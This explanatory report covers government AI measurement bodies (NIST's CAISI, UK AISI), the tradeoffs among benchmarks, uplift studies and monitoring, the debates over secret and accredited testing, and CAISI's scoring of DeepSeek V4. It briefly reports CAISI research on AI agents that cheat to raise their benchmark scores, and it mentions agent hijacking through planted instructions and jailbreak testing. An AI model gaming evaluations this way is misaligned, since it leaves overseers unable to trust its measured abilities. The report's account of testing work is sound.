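# Government measurement of AI capabilities and effects: what NIST and similar institutes can tell policymakers

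## Who measures AI for governments, and what they measure

Several governments run public bodies that test what AI models can do, develop better ways of testing them and report the results to the rest of government. In the United States this work falls mainly to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, and its small AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI and UK AISI focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

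Officials bring different questions to these bodies. A legislator may ask whether a new model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. A purchasing officer may ask whether a Chinese model is safe to install on government computers, and an economic ministry may ask whether AI makes workers more productive. Laboratory tests can answer some of these questions, but others require evidence from workplaces or a whole economy.

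### Measuring without the power to regulate

NIST is a measurement institute, a public body that develops ways of measuring and publishes methods or results but has no power to make or enforce rules. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), describes NIST's AI job as developing voluntary standards, guidelines, best practices and risk-management frameworks with the people who will use them.

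ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and then prescribes national safety standards. CAISI can do something like the crash test, but it cannot impose requirements afterwards or force a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault that a test finds.

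CAISI depends on developers' consent to test models whose weights aren't public. It has signed memoranda of understanding with frontier developers and others, and NIST (2026) describes the terms in slides on its AI work. Staff get privileged access to models before and after release, and the two sides share results confidentially. The company also waives its terms of service so that testers may try to "jailbreak" the model, that is, get it past its own safeguards. CAISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, since anyone can download and run them. In 2026 it tested two from China, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

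Legislators can still give a measurement or standard force by writing it into law, and buyers can do so by writing it into contracts. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support AI evaluation during procurement, according to NIST's list of the centre's releases. A vendor that would otherwise ignore NIST's guidelines may follow them if a federal contract depends on it.

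### Three names for the US centre

The centre began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The institute drafted guidelines and worked with its British counterpart on a pre-deployment test, in which outsiders test a model before its public release.

By May 2025 the Trump administration wanted to rename the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and an early draft of the press release left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he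 complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then gave the centre seventeen assignments, from measurement science to the analysis of global competition in AI.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The change gave CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a recruitment page last updated on 30 September, already uses the new name and refers to "a new era of Super Intelligence". The wording suggests that the renaming followed the order, which would date it to 29 or 30 September.

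The new term can mislead because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order's "SI" covers everything that American law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system, including an ordinary spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Wiley Rein also points out that existing statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence" and that their scope hasn't changed.

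The centre's tasks barely moved. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six, and they match the Commerce Department's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
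- assess what American and "adversary" systems can do, how widely foreign systems have spread and how the international competition stands;
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave);
- coordinate test methods and testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and work for US dominance of international standards.

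Most of the tasks on this list are measurement, or close to it, but guarding against foreign regulation is advocacy, and it gives a body that measures AI a stake in one answer to a policy question. The list is also narrow, with repeated references to security and rivalry with China but none to jobs, schools or consumers. CAISI's Applied Systems team, which studies AI in real workplaces, covers some of these missing subjects. So does NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, a separate and broader division with a programme on the risks and impacts of AI. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

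### Counterparts abroad

UK AISI also began as a "safety" institute and later replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. It tests advanced models for the British government and has about eight times CAISI's budget. It has tested models jointly with the US centre under both the Biden and Trump administrations.

Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the US centre founded in November 2024. Its ten members are public bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network works on measurement methods and does not license or police anything. In February 2026 it published a list of key practices and open questions for automated testing, which grew out of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI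 Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and says that CAISI will use the Network to advocate for US interests.

### Capability, effect and two kinds of error

A capability is what an AI system can do under test conditions, and a real-world effect is a change, good or bad, that results from people using AI systems. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The text was still unpublished a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework measures capability in the hope that the results will give warning of real-world effects such as those breaches.

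A test has construct validity if its score reflects what the test is said to measure. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI built with CAISI. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much a model could help a novice. But the reported results cover only how accurately models answered the questions, roughly 50% in general and 67% for the best model, and the article describes no tests with novices. A beginner may or may not be able to follow a correct written answer at a bench, so showing that models help novices requires separate evidence.

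Measurement uncertainty, which is separate from construct validity, is the range within which the true value plausibly lies, given that any test samples only some tasks and some runs of the model. Suppose a model answers half of 600 questions correctly, and the questions are a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 600, or about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 46% to 54%. A rival that scores 51% is not clearly better. More questions would narrow the range but would not improve construct validity, since a test of the wrong ability would only measure that ability more precisely.

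### From benchmark scores to national statistics

Evidence on AI ranges from laboratory tests to national statistics. Evidence nearer the national end is closer to what policymakers care about, but it arrives later and is harder to trace to a particular model. AI help with hacking serves as the example throughout.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. A hacking benchmark might consist of a few hundred programs, each with a known flaw, and the score would be the share of flaws a model finds. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and testers can run them before a model's release. But they measure performance on isolated tasks, so this one wouldn't test whether a model can choose a target, break in or stay unnoticed. Models may also have seen the tasks during training, which inflates their scores, so some testers use a held-out test, whose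 tasks they keep from developers. Scale built DualChem this way. NIST took the same approach in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping tasks secret doesn't necessarily prevent cheating, though. CAISI has published research on AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) that cheat to raise their scores, which makes those scores weak evidence of skill.

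A **simulated task or network** reproduces some of the conditions a model would face in real use. Testers build a copy of a company's systems, with machines, accounts and files, and observe how far a model gets when it has to carry out many steps in sequence. CAISI has built a similar simulation for a related problem, the hijacking of AI agents by attackers who plant instructions in material the agents read. Its staff replicated a Google Workspace suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic user files. The obstacles to a real attack are harder to reproduce. Real networks often have defenders who notice intruders and lock them out, and real attackers have to consider money and the risk of arrest. If a model takes over an undefended replica, that is serious evidence that it can do the technical work, but it isn't enough to forecast crime.

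An **uplift study** is an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without AI. Neither of the other tests includes people trying to get something done. Researchers might recruit 200 volunteers with modest computing skills, give a random half of them a model, and ask everyone to break into the same practice network. If 25 of the 100 with the model succeed and 10 of the 100 without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. These figures are invented, but they show a common difficulty. Groups of this size give an imprecise estimate, here with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25 points. The comparison matters because a model with a high benchmark score may provide little uplift, for instance to experts who would have succeeded anyway. CAISI's Applied Systems team uses uplift studies to measure productivity, and the centre has released draft guidance, *Practices for Evaluating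 SI-Driven Uplift*, for public comment until February 2027. The weak point of uplift studies of hacking is that the volunteers are law-abiding and work on the task only for the few hours or days the study lasts.

In a **field test**, people use the system in their own work. A security firm might give a model to its penetration testers, whom clients pay to break into their systems and report the holes. The test then involves real networks and deadlines. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes comparison field tests that gather users' preferences between AI systems in real workflows. These preferences are useful to a buyer, but the tool that people like best may not find the most holes. Field tests also cover only people who agree to take part, so they leave out criminals.

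**Post-deployment monitoring** is the collection of evidence on a system once people are using it, which is the first point at which anyone can observe real offenders. A developer can search its logs for customers who ask for attack code, and investigators can look for traces of AI after a breach. The evidence is incomplete because successful intruders may never be detected, victims may not report attacks, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no logs with any company. There is also no comparison group, so a record that an attacker used AI does not settle whether the attack would have failed without it. NIST's report AI 800-4 surveys current monitoring practice and its difficulties, drawing on workshops with practitioners and a literature review.

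**National statistics**, the measurements furthest from laboratory testing, come from statistical offices rather than CAISI or UK AISI. These offices survey representative samples of firms and households, and the results can show how many businesses suffered a breach in a year and what it cost them. No other source covers the majority who never file an incident report. But a rise in breaches may come from AI, worse defences, more businesses going online or better detection, and a survey cannot separate these causes unless it includes questions about them. By the time the figures are published, newer models may already have succeeded those in use during the survey year.

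## Four views on who should measure AI and what the results are for

Someone has to decide which of this evidence to collect, who collects it and who may read it. Some people in AI policy want a civilian institute such as NIST to measure AI continually and publish what it finds. Others see testing frontier models as national security work and think the results should mostly stay secret. A third group wants government to accredit and fund independent testers instead of running the tests itself. Finally, some researchers reject the idea, which often accompanies calls for better measurement, that rules should wait for the results.

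The positions can overlap. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wants CAISI to publish its findings and also supports a large role for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and collects electronic intelligence.

### A civilian institute that measures continually and publishes

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued for government measurement of AI before the American and British institutes existed. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They argue that AI keeps surprising governments because officials lack detailed and timely information about it. Facial recognition and deepfakes (realistic fake videos) spent years in research before they spread, so officials could have followed their progress in published papers and prepared. Instead, governments convene experts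 as problems come up, which Whittlestone and Clark consider too slow. They would prefer governments to use AI measurements routinely, as they use inflation figures to manage the economy.

They define measuring as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, for instance about how well a system does a task, and monitoring as measuring repeatedly so that changes become visible. Repeated measurements could show, as a single one could not, that AI tools for attacking computers were improving much faster than tools for defending them, and a government could respond by putting money into defence.

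Whittlestone and Clark want governments to measure AI already in use and to track new capabilities still in research. For systems in use, they point to two studies of face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from five companies performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems, found significant demographic disparities and published 1,200 pages of further analysis. Each study audited systems at a single point in time, and Whittlestone and Clark want such results continuously. They also want governments to fund new measures where no good ones exist. For example, recordings of many regional accents would let testers check which speakers a speech recognition system serves badly.

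Analysts would track new capabilities by counting research papers by subject, following scores on public benchmarks, and estimating the computing power, data and money behind the research. Some fields, such as robotics, would need better tests first. Robots are hard to compare because laboratories differ and the hardware breaks. Amazon ran a yearly contest for robots that pick items off shelves, but ended it in 2017 after three rounds.

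Whittlestone and Clark describe six uses for the results:

- checking whether deployed systems comply with regulations, and checking again later, since developers update their systems often;
- ranking products on fairness or energy use, so that buyers can compare them and companies have a reason to improve;
- agreeing on methods of impact assessment, so that companies don't end up marking their own work;
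- comparing the strength of different countries' AI research and industry;
- directing research money, for instance to fields with many papers but little progress on benchmarks;
- giving early warning, for example by watching where companies use large amounts of computing power.

Outside contractors could do some of the work, but officials would set the objectives and keep the main datasets and search tools. Government would also gain staff who understand the technology. Whittlestone and Clark warn that the plan could fail if a government creates a measurement body with no connection to the right departments, because its figures might then be of no use in any decision. They would therefore begin with small pilots, each tied to a policy problem and to officials who want the answer. One pilot would keep a national record of harms from AI. Another would track where firms deploy AI for economically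 important tasks, to help prepare for changes in people's jobs.

Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test what an ordinary customer could buy, and did not ask for privileged access to companies' technology. An institute that worked this way could publish freely, but it could not test a dangerous model before its release. CAISI's agreements with developers now give it earlier access but require confidentiality. Whittlestone and Clark also accepted that some security monitoring would rely on classified data, so even this founding text does not call for publishing everything.

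*Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) describes six problems in measuring AI, drawn from more than 40 presentations at a Stanford workshop in October 2019. The most basic is defining AI, since analysts who disagree about what counts will report different figures for investment, jobs and research. The second is tracking technical progress. Researchers may tune their systems to one popular dataset, which overstates what the systems can do, and they drop the dataset when it becomes too easy, which interrupts long-run comparisons. Counts of publications are a third problem, because they depend on the same disputed definition and analysts lack reliable automated ways to sort authors by country or gender.

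The remaining three problems concern effects on the world. Economists struggle to measure AI's economic impact because much of what firms put into AI, such as skills and management practices, has no market price. Effects on human rights and economic development are hard to assess because there is little structured data on where organisations use AI for social ends. Participants also lacked agreed measures for the risks of systems in use, such as fake news and surveillance. Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford, said that researchers can't wait ten years to learn whether an education programme raised people's earnings, so they need short-term measures that predict the long-term result. If a measure is poorly chosen, people may improve it at the expense of the outcome they wanted.

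Clark co-wrote both papers, the earlier one while at OpenAI, and Anthropic later argued for government measurement as a company. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) calls for ambitious funding of NIST's work on AI measurement and standards. It argues mainly that regulators can't check whether a system meets a safety threshold without tools to measure it. In a longer memo, Anthropic said NIST needed $15 million above the 2023 level and 22 more positions, which would have doubled its AI staff. NIST had already requested about half of those positions. Anthropic presented the money as groundwork for regulation rather than a replacement for it, though a developer may well prefer a measurement institute to a regulator.

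In June 2026, news organisations reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Budd then wrote to two senior White House officials, asking the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers and the many private organisations that test AI. Businesses could also use them to avoid unsafe products, as with CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The DeepSeek example is persuasive for open-weight Chinese models, which are already public, but it is much weaker support for publishing what an unreleased American model can do.

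### Testing as national security work

President Trump put much of the opposite view into practice for tests of hacking ability when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). He gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. Three bodies lead the work: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce.

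The agencies also set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order contains no public definition of the term. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The next steps are voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they may include companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come later still, although some summaries describe the 30 days as running before public release. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

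An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day period, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, welcomed the change to 30 days because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

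The official reasons for the order start with the models' growing power. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes new security problems that government and industry must handle together, and a need to protect American intellectual property and critical systems from adversaries. It does not explain why the benchmark should be secret. A plausible reason is that if the hacking tasks and threshold were published, criminals could learn which models to seek out and developers could learn how to stay just below the threshold.

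The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the order, adds that companies had already begun to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, as in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It argues in *Expert Insights* that a common framework makes such releases more uniform. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defends the voluntary approach for a different reason. He told an audience in October that once government enters the field directly, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", and that this is hard to reverse. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that Cairncross expects such involvement to slow innovation, and that he also wants AI companies to secure their technology against China.

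Support for the NSA's involvement crosses party lines. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools, since it has the government's "real computational brains", according to Defense One (2026). He was speaking about tools for the agency to use as well as test. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, also linked testing and use in August, when he said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency was already trying out a version of Anthropic's Mythos. Officials told The New York Times that the agency was using it to test American military defences and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA exploits such weaknesses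 itself, so it knows what a dangerous hacking model looks like but also has its own reasons to keep the results secret.

The best concrete argument for secrecy comes from an episode made public in December 2026. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. In a case like this, the test result is itself sensitive, because a rival who learns that an approach works knows to pursue it.

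Secrecy had limits there too, because organisations can't replace vulnerable encryption unless someone warns them. So the NSA issued a public warning and then guidelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement. Officials could withhold the method and still publish the warning. The order allows this kind of partial disclosure but doesn't require it.

Most objections concern the lack of any outside check. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company that declines to hand over its model still can't refuse the label, which the NSA applies using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". Developers may also face pressure to participate. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers that they could lose out on government contracts or selection as trusted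 partners if they don't take part. Another law firm's briefing, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form". VandeHei, relying largely on unnamed sources, writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

Outsiders have few ways to find out how the system works. In August the White House planned to show the finished framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* says the order doesn't require unclassified reports to Congress, give the Government Accountability Office a role or provide a way to get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Academics and smaller companies therefore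 can't learn what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

Five Democratic senators asked in August for a public framework and details of any appeal process. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could drive businesses and governments to Chinese ones, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. This argument should matter to an administration that justifies its policy by competition with China.

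The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could also miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a large federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers. Defense One reports that the White House has told developers the scheme excludes open-weight models. Agencies can still test those models after release, but by then anyone can download them.

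### Accredited evaluators outside government

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants independent organisations to test AI models under government supervision. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) complains that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or by firms they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since CAISI and UK AISI also test models, but the comparison with other industries is fair. Carmakers don't award their own crash-test ratings, and public companies must open their books to accredited outside auditors.

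Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that Congress create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse. (Executive Order 14409 also provides for a "clearinghouse", but that one coordinates the repair of software flaws.) The proposed clearinghouse would accredit auditors that meet minimum standards. Developers who opt in would pay it fees, which would fund the auditors and help new ones enter the market. When a model needed an audit, the clearinghouse would choose the auditor instead of the developer.

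Garcia and Siegel Singh don't give the testing to a federal agency because they expect Supreme Court decisions to weaken neutral technical oversight by agencies and expose it to more partisan influence. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove agency heads. Private auditors would be further from partisan influence, though a president who could pressure an agency might also pressure the clearinghouse that accredits the auditors.

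The main objection to having developers pay their evaluators is that an evaluator with a harsh reputation may lose its next contract. Letting developers choose their evaluator can also bias the results, even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five equally skilled evaluators would each estimate a model's risk with some random error, and the developer knows their habits well enough to pick the one who will give the lowest figure. If the errors are normally distributed, that figure will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations below the true value. Random assignment would remove this bias, and paying evaluators from a common pool would remove their fear of losing a client.

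These remedies work only for developers who opt in, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out unless buyers, insurers or legislators require an accredited audit. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that if governments neglected measurement, industry would fund measurement bodies that served narrow commercial interests. Industry would still fund the clearinghouse, but companies would no longer choose who tests their systems.

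Other supporters of independent evaluation have more confidence in competition. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes a marketplace in which evaluators sell their services to developers and organisations that deploy AI, and earn rewards for rigour and better methods. How well such a market works depends heavily on who the customer is, because a hospital that will suffer if a product fails has more reason to want a strict evaluator than a developer that needs a certificate before launch.

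Outside evaluators could also work within a classified system. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. She proposes an added check by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These have secure facilities and staff who already work with the agencies, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. Her plan would guard against technical mistakes better than against political pressure, since the defence department funds the centres.

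### Rules that do not wait for measurement

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute the idea that governments should wait for strong evidence of harm before regulating. They value evidence but worry that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks.

One reason is that the available evidence is lopsided. Companies know most about their own systems and choose what to disclose. Harms that can be counted or have happened before are easier to study than diffuse or unprecedented ones, and many researchers depend on the AI industry for jobs or funding. A lack of evidence for a harm may therefore mean only that nobody was able to look for it. Casper and his co-authors also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation.

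They conclude from this that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They set out 15 goals, including registering models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They compared Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that all seven had substantial room to do more. Rules that produce evidence leave companies mostly free to build what they like, so a government needs less proof of danger to justify them than to justify a ban.

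The tobacco comparison is imperfect. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry was disputing existing evidence. For some AI risks the evidence is missing, and a person who asks for more of it may be sincere. Reporting duties also cost money, which will burden small developers more than large ones.

In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani and co-authors (2025) are more comfortable with the phrase "evidence-based". They want scientific understanding to inform policy and policy to speed up the production of evidence. They therefore recommend incentives for testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe systems in good faith. They also note that fields differ in what they accept as credible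 evidence, so a standard that suits medicine may not suit economics.

The two groups agree on many practical steps and differ mostly in emphasis. Casper and his co-authors worry more about demands for proof being used as a delaying tactic. Neither text settles what a government should do about a possible serious harm while the evidence is still coming in. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Its 2026 edition warns that early action may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

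Whether to adopt a rule now or wait for a study depends partly on how long the study takes, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a risk is real, in which case it does 100 units of damage a year, and that a rule preventing all the damage costs 10 units a year. Keeping the rule for five years costs 50. If the government instead waits a year for a conclusive study and adopts the rule only if the risk is real, the expected cost over the five years is 28, with 20 for damage in the first year and 8 for the rule afterwards. Each further year of waiting adds 18, so if the study takes three years, the expected cost is 64 and keeping the rule from the start is cheaper.

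A temporary rule does better than either option. If the government adopts it immediately and repeals it if a one-year study finds no danger, the expected cost is 18. But this works only if the rule doesn't interfere with the study and legislators actually repeal it, and the warning about entrenchment is a reason to doubt that they would.

### Where the disagreement is about facts

This dispute is partly about values, such as how much secrecy a democracy should tolerate, and partly about facts that someone could check.

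VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as small and widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Neither source compares the two agencies' results. The government could compare them by giving both agencies the same model and seeing what each finds. CISA's capacity is more doubtful because, according to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

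Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders probably depends on how much detail is published. A report that a model leaks its users' data helps buyers, while a working method for breaking encryption mostly helps thieves until organisations have replaced the old software. There is little reason to classify both if officials can usually separate the warning from the method, but the case for broad secrecy is much stronger if they usually can't.

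**Do developers get more favorable results from evaluators they choose?** The arithmetic above shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. A clearinghouse could find out by randomly assigning a second evaluator to a sample of models that the developers' chosen evaluators had already tested. Large, consistent gaps between the two sets of results would justify central assignment.

CAISI's agreements, the order's 30-day access and the clearinghouse's fees all depend on companies' consent. A company may stop cooperating when testers consider a model dangerous and the company badly wants to sell it. If that happens, voluntary testing will produce the least information about the models for which it is most needed.

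**How soon will useful evidence arrive?** With the invented figures above, waiting beat a permanent rule only if the study took less than about two years. A government that expects good evidence within months can reasonably wait, provided the harm in the meantime is bearable. However, a quick benchmark score that doesn't predict real-world effects would not give it the evidence it needs.

All four views assume that decision-makers would use the results at least some of the time. Transformer gives a discouraging example in which officials took a frontier model offline. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, and the centre's head had reportedly been briefed on its capabilities, yet the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

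## How a government institute scores a model

In April 2026 CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. To get that estimate, CAISI had to decide which tests to run, how much effort to allow each model and how to combine the results. CAISI explains most of these decisions in its 1 May report (CAISI, 2026), so outsiders can work out how much the estimate depends on them.

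### Nine tests under equal conditions

CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results. An evaluator that runs twenty tests and reports only the nine that suit its conclusion can make almost any model look good or bad.

The nine benchmarks cover five domains. For hacking, CAISI used CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard "capture the flag" puzzles in which a model must break into a program or system and retrieve a secret. The two software tests are SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix real faults in open-source programs, and PortBench, in which they rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. The science questions go up to PhD level, the mathematics problems come from advanced high school competitions, and ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract reasoning puzzles.

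The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek V4 solved, next to two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
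| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| All domains | CAISI's combined rating | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

Two of the nine tests are held out. CAISI built PortBench and has not published its tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, holds the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used and calls them "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them.

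CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. A mistake at this stage, such as cutting off the model's reasoning too early, could make a good model score poorly. To check for such mistakes, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results, its score on GPQA-Diamond.

The hacking and software tests need a program called a scaffold, because the model works as an agent. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results until the model finishes or runs out of budget. CAISI gave every model the same scaffold and the same budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without a common limit, a model could get a higher score just by using more tokens. The limit was 1 million weighted tokens per task for the puzzles and PortBench, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

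CAISI weights tokens because an agent rereads its own history at every step, which takes little compute but adds up to very large token counts. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese open-weight model, gives the formula. Each token the model writes counts in full, each distinct token it reads counts 23%, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts another 2%. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 distinct ones, and rereading brings its total input to 10 million, it has used 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000 weighted tokens, nearly the whole SWE-Bench budget.

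Other evaluators use different scaffolds and budgets from CAISI's. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than theirs, probably for this reason. It is therefore safer to compare a CAISI score with another CAISI score than with a score a developer has announced.

### From percentages to one rating

CAISI scores models using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty together, from the record of which models got which tasks right. A plain average of the nine percentages would instead treat a point gained on an easy test as equal to a point gained on a hard one.

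CAISI chose the simplest version, the one-parameter model, in which difficulty is the only thing that distinguishes one task from another:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

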